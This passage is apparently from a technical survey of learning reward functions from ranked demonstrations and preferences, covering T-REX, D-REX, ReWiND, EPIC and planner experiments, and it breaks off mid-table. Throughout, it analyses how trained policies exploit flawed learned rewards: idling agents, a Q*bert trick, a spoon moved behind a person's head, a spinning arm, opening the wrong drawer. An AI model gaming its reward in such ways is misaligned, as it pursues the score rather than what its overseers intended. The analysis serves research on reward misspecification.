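TimeRewarder's policies received the success bonus in all these comparisons, so the results don't show how well the learned reward works alone. T-REX's policies had no such signal, although the MuJoCo robots did receive the simulator's control penalty. Liu and colleagues also ran a test without the bonus, to which they added BCO. They report a lack of successes within 200,000 steps, but it is unclear whether this applies to TimeRewarder or only to BCO. They also report strong results at pushing a cube in another simulator. They say those policies were trained purely on the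 learned rewards, but also that the setup was identical to the Meta-World one, so it is unclear whether the policies received the bonus.

TimeRewarder's policies probably didn't beat the demonstrator on success rate, because the scripted policies that gave the demonstrations already solve these tasks. TimeRewarder's policies might have finished the tasks faster, but Liu and colleagues compare how quickly the policies learned, not how quickly they completed the tasks.

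Another test covered three tasks. For each, TimeRewarder learned from one Meta-World video and 20 videos of people doing a real version of the task. Success rates were low with either source alone and substantially higher with both. With 100 Meta-World videos, adding the human videos made little difference to the final result.

### Making failures by rewinding successes

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward that also depends on a written instruction, so that a robot can practice tasks without new demonstrations. The network takes the first t frames of a T-frame video and learns to predict t/T if the instruction matches the video, or 0 if it doesn't. To simulate failures, ReWiND plays part of a successful video backward. Suppose a ten-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup. Stopping at frame 6 and rewinding three frames makes it look as though the robot grasped the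 cup and then lost it. The targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6, then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

Rewinding improved the reward's ranking of failed and successful attempts. For 17 Meta-World tasks absent from the robot training data, Zhang and colleagues collected videos of failures, near-successes and successes from partly trained policies. The reward's ordering of these three groups had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the correct order, which fell to 0.56 without the rewound videos.

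Video-Language Critic (VLC), an earlier method that trains its reward to be higher for later frames than for earlier ones, had a correlation of −0.18 on the same test. But its reward rose fairly consistently with time on successful videos of the same tasks (correlation 0.64), which shows that a reward can track progress within successful attempts without distinguishing them from failures.

ReWiND gives the progress score itself as the reward at every step, the scheme that rewarded waiting in the five-state example. It also gives a bonus for success and then ends the episode. In simulation, the bonus is 200 and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. A robot that never finishes can collect at most 128, so finishing is always better. On the real robot, the bonus is 125 and the limit is 250 steps, so waiting at a score of 0.75 for the whole episode would earn 187.5 without discounting, more than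 the bonus.

Discounting is also needed, because the bonus alone doesn't stop a robot from waiting before it finishes the task. With γ at 0.99, which ReWiND uses for pre-training in simulation, delaying success by one step reduces the discounted value of the final reward by 1%. That is a loss of about 2.0 in simulation and 1.26 with the real robot's bonus, while a step of waiting adds at most 1. Finishing at once is better in both cases, but by a small margin on the real robot, where a γ of 0.995 would make waiting better for scores above 0.63.

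Zhang and colleagues tested whether the reward could teach new tasks. They trained the reward and an initial policy on 20 Meta-World tasks with five demonstrations each, then had the policy practice on eight other tasks for 100,000 steps. ReWiND succeeded 79% of the time and VLC about 40%, while the initial policy without practice was close to zero. These averages exclude the best and worst quarters of the results. They also chose the eight tasks partly because the initial policy behaved reasonably on them.

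On a pair of inexpensive real robot arms, an hour of practice raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With VLC's reward, it rose only from 8% to 10%. The tasks included separating cups, folding a towel and opening a trash bin surrounded by clutter. Some are new only in their scene or wording, since opening the red bin and putting the orange cup on the red plate were also demonstrated tasks. A person watched every attempt, judged whether it had succeeded and reset the scene.

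The robot improved greatly on its initial policy but not on its demonstrators, whose recordings Zhang and colleagues assume to be successful. ReWiND instead goes beyond its demonstrations by applying its reward to tasks and scenes that nobody demonstrated. Practice didn't help when the initial policy confidently did the wrong task.

### When later frames aren't closer to the goal

Many tasks require a robot to retrace its path, so the same image can appear at different stages. Liu and colleagues give a six-frame example in which the hand reaches toward a drawer, puts an object inside and withdraws. The second and fifth frames look identical but are four steps and one step from the end. A network that takes only single frames as input learns the average, 2.5, for both. It therefore estimates the distances to the goal as 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 0 instead of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

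If the reward at each step is the drop in estimated distance, the robot receives 2.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5 and 2.5. It gets half of the total for its first reach toward the drawer, then a penalty for continuing the task correctly. The total is still right, so a policy that plans far enough ahead can learn the whole sequence, but a policy that has only just learned to reach may stop there. Liu and colleagues propose giving the network several past frames so that it can distinguish the two visits. They list frequent back-and-forth motion as a current limitation.

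Repeated subtasks cause the same difficulty when the scene doesn't show how many repetitions are done. If a robot is racking five plates, the number in the rack shows how far it has gotten, but scrubbing a plate may leave no such trace. ReWiND's reward failed to rise properly during a successful demonstration in which two arms passed a sponge between them and scrubbed a plate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of two-armed robots in the training data, a partly hidden sponge and poor camera angles. The repetition may also have contributed, because frames several seconds apart can look the same.

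Pauses affect the two kinds of training differently. If the person holds still from frame 30 to frame 70 of a 100-frame video, a network that predicts t/T from single frames gives the motionless scene its average target, 0.5. The score then jumps by about 0.2 when the robot enters that position and again when it leaves, as much as it normally rises over 20 frames. In the frame-ranking loss, two identical frames always have equal scores, so comparing them has no effect on training. Yang and colleagues also describe their ranking as independent of how long it takes to reach a state. Both kinds of training can still go wrong if something irrelevant changes during the pause, such as a shadow moving across the table.

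A network can also learn to measure elapsed time. When Zhang and colleagues gave ReWiND's network the position of every frame in the video, the correlation between its scores and time on new successful videos rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but its ability to order failures, near-successes and successes fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They suggest that the network learned to predict rising progress whatever the video showed. The final version marks the position of only the first frame.

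Failed demonstrations are the most serious problem for frame-based methods. If a person racks four plates and drops the fifth at the end, the frame-ranking loss gives the broken plate a higher score than the intact one. Rank2Reward, TimeRewarder and ReWiND avoid this by assuming that their demonstrations are good, the assumption T-REX was designed to remove. T-REX can learn from the failed attempt if someone ranks it below a better one.

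Backward pairs and rewound videos replace only some of the missing failures. In TimeRewarder's experiments, removing the backward pairs sharply reduced success at basketball and at pushing a kettle with a stick, where failed grasps are common. A failed grasp resembles a successful one played backward, but reversing a successful video can't show a plate breaking, because it only returns the plate to the table.

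## Tests that compare the learned reward with the true one

A policy's score depends on how good the learned reward is and how well reinforcement learning optimized it. To separate the two, several groups have compared learned and true rewards directly on recorded trajectories. This works only on benchmarks, where researchers have the true reward.

### Reading an extrapolation plot

Brown and colleagues checked T-REX's rewards with a scatter plot of trajectories. The horizontal axis is the true return, and the vertical axis is the return under the learned reward, rescaled to the same range. Some points are demonstrations, and others are new trajectories, including some far better than the best demonstration. The reward extrapolates if the points keep rising past the best demonstration. If they flatten out, good and very good behavior get similar returns under the learned reward.

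The learned reward tracked the true return well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and less well in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Pong, it gave higher values to long games with no clear winner. The demonstrator lost by six points even in the best demonstration, so lasting longer may well have correlated with playing better in the training data.

Among the robots, Ant had the weakest correlation between the learned and true rewards, and Brown and colleagues blame this for T-REX's failure on Ant in stage 2. But their plot shows the reward learned in stage 1, where Ant did beat the best demonstration, rather than the reward that failed in stage 2.

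Brown and colleagues made similar plots for D-REX, adding the noisy trajectories from the cloned policy. They report a fairly strong correlation on most tasks, although D-REX was never given a ranking or a true return. Neither paper gives correlation coefficients for its plots.

A high correlation can hide errors among the best trajectories, which matter most for extrapolation. Suppose ten trajectories have true returns of 1 to 10, and the learned reward scores them correctly except that it swaps the 8 and the 10. The correlation is still 0.95, but the learned reward ranks the best three trajectories in reverse order.

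### When the plot and the policy disagree

When plotted, T-REX's learned reward for Q\*bert tracked the true reward poorly, yet its policy scored far above the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues found that the policy had learned to score points repeatedly by luring an enemy, Coily, into jumping off the edge. No demonstration showed this trick, so the high score is weak evidence that the reward captured the demonstrator's intent. On Seaquest, the learned reward tracked the true one well, but the policy scored only slightly above the best demonstration. The robot experiments by Kharyal and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues, described earlier, produced similar mismatches.

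### How much of the gain could come from survival?

Because T-REX and D-REX pass their Atari rewards through a sigmoid, a network that had learned nothing and always output 0 would still give the policy a reward of 0.5 for every step it survived. To test whether rewarding survival alone explains the results, Brown and colleagues trained PPO with a reward of 1 for every step, in the same setup as D-REX. The last column of the table shows how much of D-REX's gain over the best demonstration this survival reward achieved.

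| Game | Best demonstration | Survival reward | D-REX | Share of D-REX's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,584 | 7,220 | 67% |
| Breakout | 59 | 68.9 | 94.7 | 28% |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 247.9 | None |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 | D-REX had no gain |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 17,074 | 22,544 | 75% |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 | None |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,123 | None |

A reward for survival alone could explain most of the gain in Beam Rider and Q\*bert and about a quarter of it in Breakout. It can't explain the gains in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can make a game last indefinitely by doing nothing. In Space Invaders, the survival policy beat the average demonstration score (539) but not the best. D-REX beat the survival policy in every game except Pong, so its learned reward usually contains more than a bonus for staying alive.

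The survival policy uses no demonstrations, so its scores are also a useful baseline for T-REX, which trained PPO for the same number of frames. In five of the seven games that the two papers share, the survival policy beat the best demonstration given to T-REX, though only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. Beating the best demonstration in those five games therefore doesn't show that T-REX learned the demonstrator's goal. T-REX outperformed the survival policy in six of the seven games, which is better evidence that it did. The exception is Beam Rider, where T-REX scored 3,336 and the survival policy 5,584, even though T-REX's plot for that game was one of the good ones.

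Longer survival can also make the plots look better. A longer game usually has a higher score and more steps on which to collect reward, so a reward of 1 per step would produce a rising plot in many games. The Atari plots don't control for this, unlike Chen and colleagues' tests on Hopper and Ant.

### Attention maps

Brown and colleagues also tested which parts of the screen affect the learned reward. They covered one 3-by-3 patch of pixels at a time with the game's background color and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. They added up the absolute changes for each pixel to make a heat map, called an attention map. They made these maps for the screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

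T-REX's map for Beam Rider is easy to interpret. The highest-scoring screen shows the player destroying an enemy ship, and the reward depends on the approaching ships and the player's shot. The lowest-scoring screen shows an enemy shot destroying the player's ship. In Space Invaders, the highest-scoring screen has no aliens left, so the reward gave a sensible score to a better outcome than any demonstration achieved.

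In Q\*bert, the maps highlight various stairs, but Brown and colleagues could not interpret the pattern for either T-REX or D-REX. In Enduro, T-REX's reward responds partly to the odometer, which the masks had left visible, and D-REX's highest-scoring screen shows the change in lighting as the car enters a new section of the track. A network could use either cue to measure progress without learning anything about passing other cars.

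The maps show where the network is sensitive, but not whether each change raises or lowers the learned reward. A bright spot on the bricks in Breakout would look the same whether the network gave more reward for intact bricks or destroyed ones. The method can also miss an object if another part of the screen provides the same information, because covering only one of them may barely change the reward. In Pong, T-REX's map sensibly highlights the ball and paddles, even though the learned reward is higher for long, indecisive games.

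*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) recommends using such maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with hand-made inputs. For Enduro, one could change only the odometer reading and see whether the predicted reward rises. These tests give more detail but take longer to construct. Another option is to learn the reward as a decision tree that people can read, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that this can reduce performance, and instead explains the reward after training.

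### What the held-out trajectories leave out

The main weakness of the extrapolation plots is that they contain no trajectories from a policy trained on the learned reward. For D-REX, the better trajectories came from PPO agents trained on the true reward for longer than the demonstrator, and T-REX's probably did too. The plots therefore show how the learned reward scores behavior that is good under the true reward, but a policy trained on the learned reward may behave quite differently.

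The earlier walking example, where the true reward is distance minus falls, shows how a wrong reward can pass this test. Suppose an agent trained longer on the true reward covers a distance of 8 without falling.

| Trajectory | True return | Reward distance only | Penalize falls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst demonstration | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Middle demonstration | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Best demonstration | 5 | 6 | −1 |
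| Held-out attempt | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Both incomplete rewards produce a straight-line plot with a correlation of 1. But a policy that maximizes distance alone would choose the reckless run, which has a true return of 0. The held-out attempt can't reveal this error because it continues the pattern in the demonstrations, where distance and falls change together.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

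Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, summarized these scatter plots with a single number, the correlation between returns under the two rewards. They also showed that this number can be misleading, because rewards that look different can have the same optimal policies. For any function Φ(s) that scores states, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't change which policy is best. This is called potential shaping, and rewarding changes in a progress score is an example. If episodes start in different states, shaping can raise or lower the correlation between returns arbitrarily.

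Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes the shaping from each reward R:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are independent random states. If shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the first term, it subtracts the same amount from the average of γR(s′, A, S′), and the two cancel. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

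EPIC distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also treats it as crucial that direct comparisons of rewards ignore shaping.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured distances on transitions from an expert policy and from a mixture of expert and random behavior, then trained new policies on each reward and averaged the returns over nine runs.

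| Reward | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | Policy's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The reward learned from preferences was close to the true one and produced a nearly expert policy. This is encouraging for T-REX, which learns from comparisons in a similar way, though a program supplied the preferences here. The AIRL rewards were much farther from the true reward. The policies trained alongside them earned good returns of about −5, but policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. T-REX and D-REX also train a new policy on a finished reward, so they face the same risk.

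Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to fool these tests. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Experts never go there, so Mirage looks perfect on expert data, but a policy trained on Mirage does terribly. The correlation between returns is even easier to fool. The distances Gleave and colleagues published convert to a correlation of about 0.94 for Mirage even on the mixed data, as high as SSRR's correlations on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

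Their main theorem explains why the choice of test data matters so much. It limits how much true return a policy loses by being optimal for the learned reward instead of the true one:

loss ≤ 16K · ‖R‖₂ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that, for every transition and time step, K times the transition's frequency in the test data is at least its frequency under either optimal policy. If the learned reward's optimal policy produces a transition that never appears in the test data, no finite K is large enough and the guarantee does not hold. Held-out trajectories from agents trained on the true reward can easily leave out such transitions.

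*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC, by covering every conceivable transition, evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values can be inaccurate. For example, randomly paired states can include a robot jumping across a room in one step, and the score a network gives that transition may have little to do with how useful the network is.

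### Do offline scores predict which policy will be better?

Researchers who don't have the true reward often check how many held-out preferences the learned reward predicts correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that rewards with over 90% accuracy on this test could still produce very bad policies on simulated robots.

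Recent tests on language models have had mixed results. A language model's reward model scores whole responses, and developers can use these scores in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model to produce responses that score higher. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted performance in best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family. This fits the maze results, since best-of-N sampling only chooses among responses that the original model already produces.

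Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even though they measured both on prompts from the training set.

Part of the reason is that some reward errors help training. In the simplest case they analyzed, the learning algorithm raises the score of response y at the rate:

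π(y) · [r(y) − V]

Here π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) is its reward, and V is the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all others have a reward of −1. The mediocre response's score initially rises about 175 times as fast, so the model can get stuck on it. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 would help the model find the best one sooner.

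Shang and colleagues designed an accuracy score that ignores some of the harmless errors. It usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

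## Experiments in which policies exploit the learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the learned reward. If that reward is too high for some behavior, the policy tends to adopt the behavior, and the learned return can rise while the true return stalls or falls. The Atari experiments with T-REX and D-REX produced two cases of this, and a third that looks similar but has a different cause.

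### Close games, idle agents and a flaw in Q\*bert

In Pong, Brown and colleagues found that T-REX's reward favored long games without a clear winner. A possible but untested explanation comes from the game's scoring. A game ends when one player reaches 21 points, so a 21–0 loss takes 21 points and a 21–15 loss takes 36. The demonstrator lost every game, and among losses, more points played always means a better score. A reward of 1 for every point played would therefore correctly rank the demonstrations, as well as losses narrower than any demonstrated. But it would give a 21–0 win the same low reward as a 21–0 loss, because both take 21 points. A policy that maximized this reward would produce games decided by a single point.

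T-REX's policy lost by 2 points on average, which fits this explanation. The best demonstration lost by 6 points, so a policy can exploit an error in the learned reward and still outperform the demonstrator.

The idle D-REX agents exploited a gap in the ranked data. According to Brown and colleagues, the learned reward often gave a small positive amount just for staying alive, and some policies collected it by sitting at the start screen almost indefinitely. Suppose playing earns 0.5 per step but the game ends after 2,000 steps, while the start screen earns 0.1 per step. Without discounting, an agent that waits for more than 10,000 steps collects more than one that plays. The noisy trajectories probably contained few long waits, so ranking them did little to lower the reward for waiting. The researchers filled the gap by adding recordings of inaction and ranking them last, but they knew to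 do so only because trained policies had already failed.

In Q\*bert, the policies exploited the game itself. T-REX's trick with the enemy Coily and D-REX's scoring loophole, both described earlier, raised the game score, so the policies succeeded if the score is the true reward. If the demonstrator instead wanted to play the game as its designers intended, the problem is the game's scoring. A learned reward that matched the score more closely would not prevent these tricks, because a policy trained directly on the score could also find them.

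### Accurate rewards, failed policies

Tien and colleagues studied such failures systematically in three simulated tasks, in work released in 2022 and published in 2023. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and made it act at random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. D-REX generates trajectories the same way, except that it starts from a clone of a weak demonstrator. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, which form 52,326 pairs. The true reward determined which trajectory in each pair was better, so the labels contained no errors. The reward network's input also included everything needed to compute the true reward.

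They then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps and compared it with one trained on the true reward. The table shows averages over three runs. Test accuracy is the share of 1,770 new pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
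| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | −47.2 | 248.4 |

Accuracy on the training pairs was about the same as on the test pairs, so overfitting in the usual sense doesn't explain these results. More data didn't reliably help. In Feeding, success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 60% with 52,326, but in Itch Scratching it stayed near zero. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

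### Was the reward wrong, or the training?

A good reward can also produce a bad policy if reinforcement learning fails to find the behavior that the reward scores highest. To check for this, Tien and colleagues scored both policies under the learned reward:

| Task | Policy trained on the learned reward | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 |
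| Itch Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 |

If training had simply fallen short, the good policy would have the higher learned return, because it would be an example of the behavior that training failed to find. Instead, the bad policy had the higher learned return on all three tasks. More training might have raised it further, but would have had no reason to replace the bad behavior with the expert's. The learned reward is therefore wrong about which of the two policies is better. (A third behavior could still score well under both rewards, so the comparison doesn't prove that everything the learned reward favors is bad.)

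The same check led to a different conclusion on HalfCheetah. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward had a true return of 1,237, far below the expert's 3,447. But the learned reward correctly ranked the policy below the expert, at 191 against 816, so the failure was in the reinforcement learning. With only 780 pairs, the learned reward itself was wrong.

Tien and colleagues attribute the better rewards on HalfCheetah to the task's simplicity. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. HalfCheetah is also the robot on which T-REX and D-REX beat the best demonstration by large margins.

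### A spoon behind the head

In Feeding, part of the true reward is the negative distance between the spoon and the mouth. The training trajectories nearly all approached from in front of the face, and the network learned to use the signed distance instead, which becomes negative behind the mouth. The two versions give these rewards at different positions, in centimeters:

| Spoon position | Minus the absolute distance | Minus the signed distance |
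|---|---|---|
| 30 in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 behind | −10 | 10 |
| 30 behind | −30 | 30 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the face, so comparing trajectories there can't distinguish them. Held-out accuracy won't detect the error either if the test trajectories also stay in front. The error matters only once a policy moves the spoon past the mouth, where the learned reward keeps rising, so the robot earns more for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them.

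Tien and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how the learned reward responded to small changes in position. A correct reward's response would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth, but the learned reward's response stayed nearly constant. The policy still fed the person in 60% of trials.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the network learned a small positive weight on speed. Suppose the weight is 0.01 and speeds in the data range from 0 to 5. Speed then changes the reward by at most 0.05 per step, which barely affects the ranking of trajectories. A policy that spins at 500 gets an extra 5 per step, which could outweigh the penalty for missing the target. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, where the arm wasn't spinning.

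Both rewards extrapolate a pattern in the data almost linearly, as T-REX does when it learns from slow robots that faster is better. This works when the true reward follows the same pattern beyond the data, as it does for running speed but not for a spoon approaching a mouth.

### What made the learned rewards worse

Tien and colleagues next varied the inputs, the network and the labels. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the tip's position relative to the target and on the size of the motor commands. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more of them remained. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the robot exploited the spoon's position, which the reward depends on.

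Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance first rose, then fell below that of the smallest network. With little data, larger networks tended to do worse.

In one test, labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, and less than 3% of them were wrong. The learned reward's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies did far worse. T-REX's tolerance of about 15% wrong labels on Hopper, a simpler task, therefore doesn't hold for learning from rankings in general.

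Leaving relevant information out of the reward network's input also hurt performance. In Feeding, when the input didn't include what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy that lacked the same information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. The same problem could affect T-REX on Atari, where masks hide parts of the screen.

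In this test, a learned reward with full information led to 97% success, compared with 60% in the main experiment, so the failure in Feeding was avoidable. A larger reward network may explain the difference, since Feeding was the task where added capacity helped.

Itch Scratching was harder to fix. A valid scratch requires contact with the right spot, enough movement since the last contact and limited force, all at once. The network did not learn this combination even with more data, a larger size or fewer irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully, which supplied much of what the network was supposed to learn.

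### How far this applies to ranked demonstrations

These experiments don't show how often an accurate reward leads to bad behavior, because Tien and colleagues chose tasks on which the problem occurs.

Tien and colleagues also used different training data from T-REX and D-REX. Their noise-free trajectories came from an expert, so the best behavior in the data was already close to optimal, and the policies failed to match it. T-REX and D-REX start from poor demonstrations, which a policy may improve on even with a flawed reward, as in Pong. Tien and colleagues compared their policies with the expert rather than the average trajectory in the dataset, so their results don't directly test whether a policy can beat a weak demonstrator.

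Using noise to generate the data is probably not the cause. On Reacher, Tien and colleagues also learned rewards from trajectories of successive checkpoints of an agent in training, as in the original T-REX experiments. Policies trained with rewards learned from the noisy expert performed as well as or better than policies trained with these rewards.

### How optimization leaves the training data

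The training data doesn't correct a learned reward's errors in unfamiliar states, and optimization moves the policy toward states where the learned reward is too high. The policy then collects more of its experience in those states, but the errors remain because the reward is fixed.

Tien and colleagues measured this with EPIC, the distance described in the previous section, which is 0 when two rewards are equivalent. They compared each learned reward with the true reward, first on the reward network's training data and then on the states the policy visited.

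| Comparison | Reward | EPIC distance, training data | EPIC distance, policy's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Smaller | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Network size | Larger | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Labels (Feeding) | Correct | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels (Feeding) | Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

In both comparisons, the reward that looked better on the training data was worse on the states the policy visited, so choosing by fit to the data would have picked the wrong reward. The failure caused by hiding the food information was an exception. The distance was about 0.7 on both sets of states, so a check on the training data would have caught it, given access to the true reward.

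Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give a bound that relates the possible damage to the strength of the optimization. Suppose a robot considers N possible plans and, instead of choosing among them evenly, chooses only among the k plans with the highest learned return. With learned and true returns on the same scale, the bound is:

|predicted improvement − true improvement| ≤ σ · √(N/k − 1)

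Here σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward's errors across the plans. An error that all plans share doesn't matter, because it doesn't change which plans rank highest. If k equals N, the robot makes no selection and the bound is zero. If the robot picks the single best of 256 plans, the square root is about 16, so a σ of 0.5 could make the predicted improvement too high by about 8.

No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions about the errors. As the number of plans grows, the worst case grows faster than the benefit of searching. If predicted returns follow a normal distribution, increasing the number of plans from 256 to 10,000 raises the best predicted return from about 2.8 to about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, on average, while the multiplier on the error rises from 16 to 100. Considering more plans therefore requires a more accurate reward. Real errors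 are rarely arranged in the worst possible way, so the bound limits what can be guaranteed but does not predict typical results.

### Searching harder against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose also tested how much damage occurs in practice. Their robots plan with the learned reward at every step instead of training a policy on it. A cloned policy proposes a sequence of 20 actions, and the planner makes 256 noisy variations and scores each one with the learned reward. The robot then takes the first action of a weighted average of the variations. The search is gentle when the weights are nearly equal and hard when nearly all the weight goes to the variations with the highest scores.

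The planner used the simulator itself to predict the result of each plan, so errors in predicting the robot's motion can't explain the failures. The table shows average true returns. In the last two tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate.

| Task and preference labels | Cloned policy | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
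| HalfCheetah, 2,000 from crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 from crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 from a program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 from a person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 from a program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search on the learned reward did worse than gentle search in every row, and worse than the cloned policy it started from. With the true reward, the same search improved on the cloned policy except on Hopper. There, the robot often fell beyond the planner's 20-step horizon, so most of the loss on Hopper isn't due to the learned reward.

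On HalfCheetah, a light search seemed to help and an aggressive one seemed to hurt, although the cloned policy's return is uncertain (standard error 114). If the pattern is real, a learned reward may be good enough to improve moderately on a demonstrator but not to optimize fully.

A hard search on the learned reward sometimes helped, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392 when the arm had to open a window. Where it hurt, more labels sometimes solved the problem. With 2,000 labels from the program, a hard search opened the drawer reliably and returned 948, compared with 898 for the cloned policy, but on the plate task the return still fell to 319.

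The most accurate reward gave the worst result on the drawer task. On the pairs the person could decide, their labels agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the resulting reward predicted 97% of held-out labels. Yet a hard search with this reward never opened the drawer in 20 attempts. In the recorded example, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle.

The problem seems to be the 55 of 300 pairs that the person marked as too close to call. When a program labeled all 300 pairs correctly, a hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 attempts. Removing 55 pairs at random gave the same result, but removing the 55 close ones lowered that to 0 of 10. The obvious comparisons were enough for high accuracy, but planning required distinguishing between similar plans. For robots, D-REX skips pairs with similar noise levels, which made training more stable but could cause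 the same problem.

Accuracy on held-out labels also didn't predict how well a reward ranked the plans the planner considered. The drawer reward learned from 500 labels was 88% accurate, but its correlation with the true return across the 256 plans was 0.07.

Harder search didn't always raise the learned return, either. When Bakshi and Bose scored the robot's executed behavior with the learned reward, harder search raised the score in the drawer task with the program's labels, but lowered it with the person's labels and in the plate task. They suggest that in these cases the planner kept choosing plans that looked good at one step but no longer did when it replanned at the next. Checking for a high learned return with a low true return would miss this kind of failure.

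The two researchers provided the human labels themselves, and most results average only ten runs. But the effect also appeared with a reward computed from camera images. That reward predicted held-out labels about as well as the original (87%), but a hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 attempts.

### When success and failure rise together

A rising success rate doesn't rule out exploitation. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores video of a robot against a written instruction. Besides success, the main measure was how often the robot opened the upper drawer instead. Before this training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage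 points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another general-purpose model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, Robometer appeared to be working. It also scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, however, that figure was only 54%, which is close to guessing. Other failures were almost five times as common, and the overall figure implies that successes outscored those about 91% of the time. These easier comparisons raised the average enough to hide the poor result on the wrong drawer, much as in the labels for Bakshi and Bose's drawer.

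Luo and colleagues explain the joint rise with a standard result about training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The following example uses invented rewards and starting frequencies close to those in the experiment:

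| Outcome | Reward | Before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
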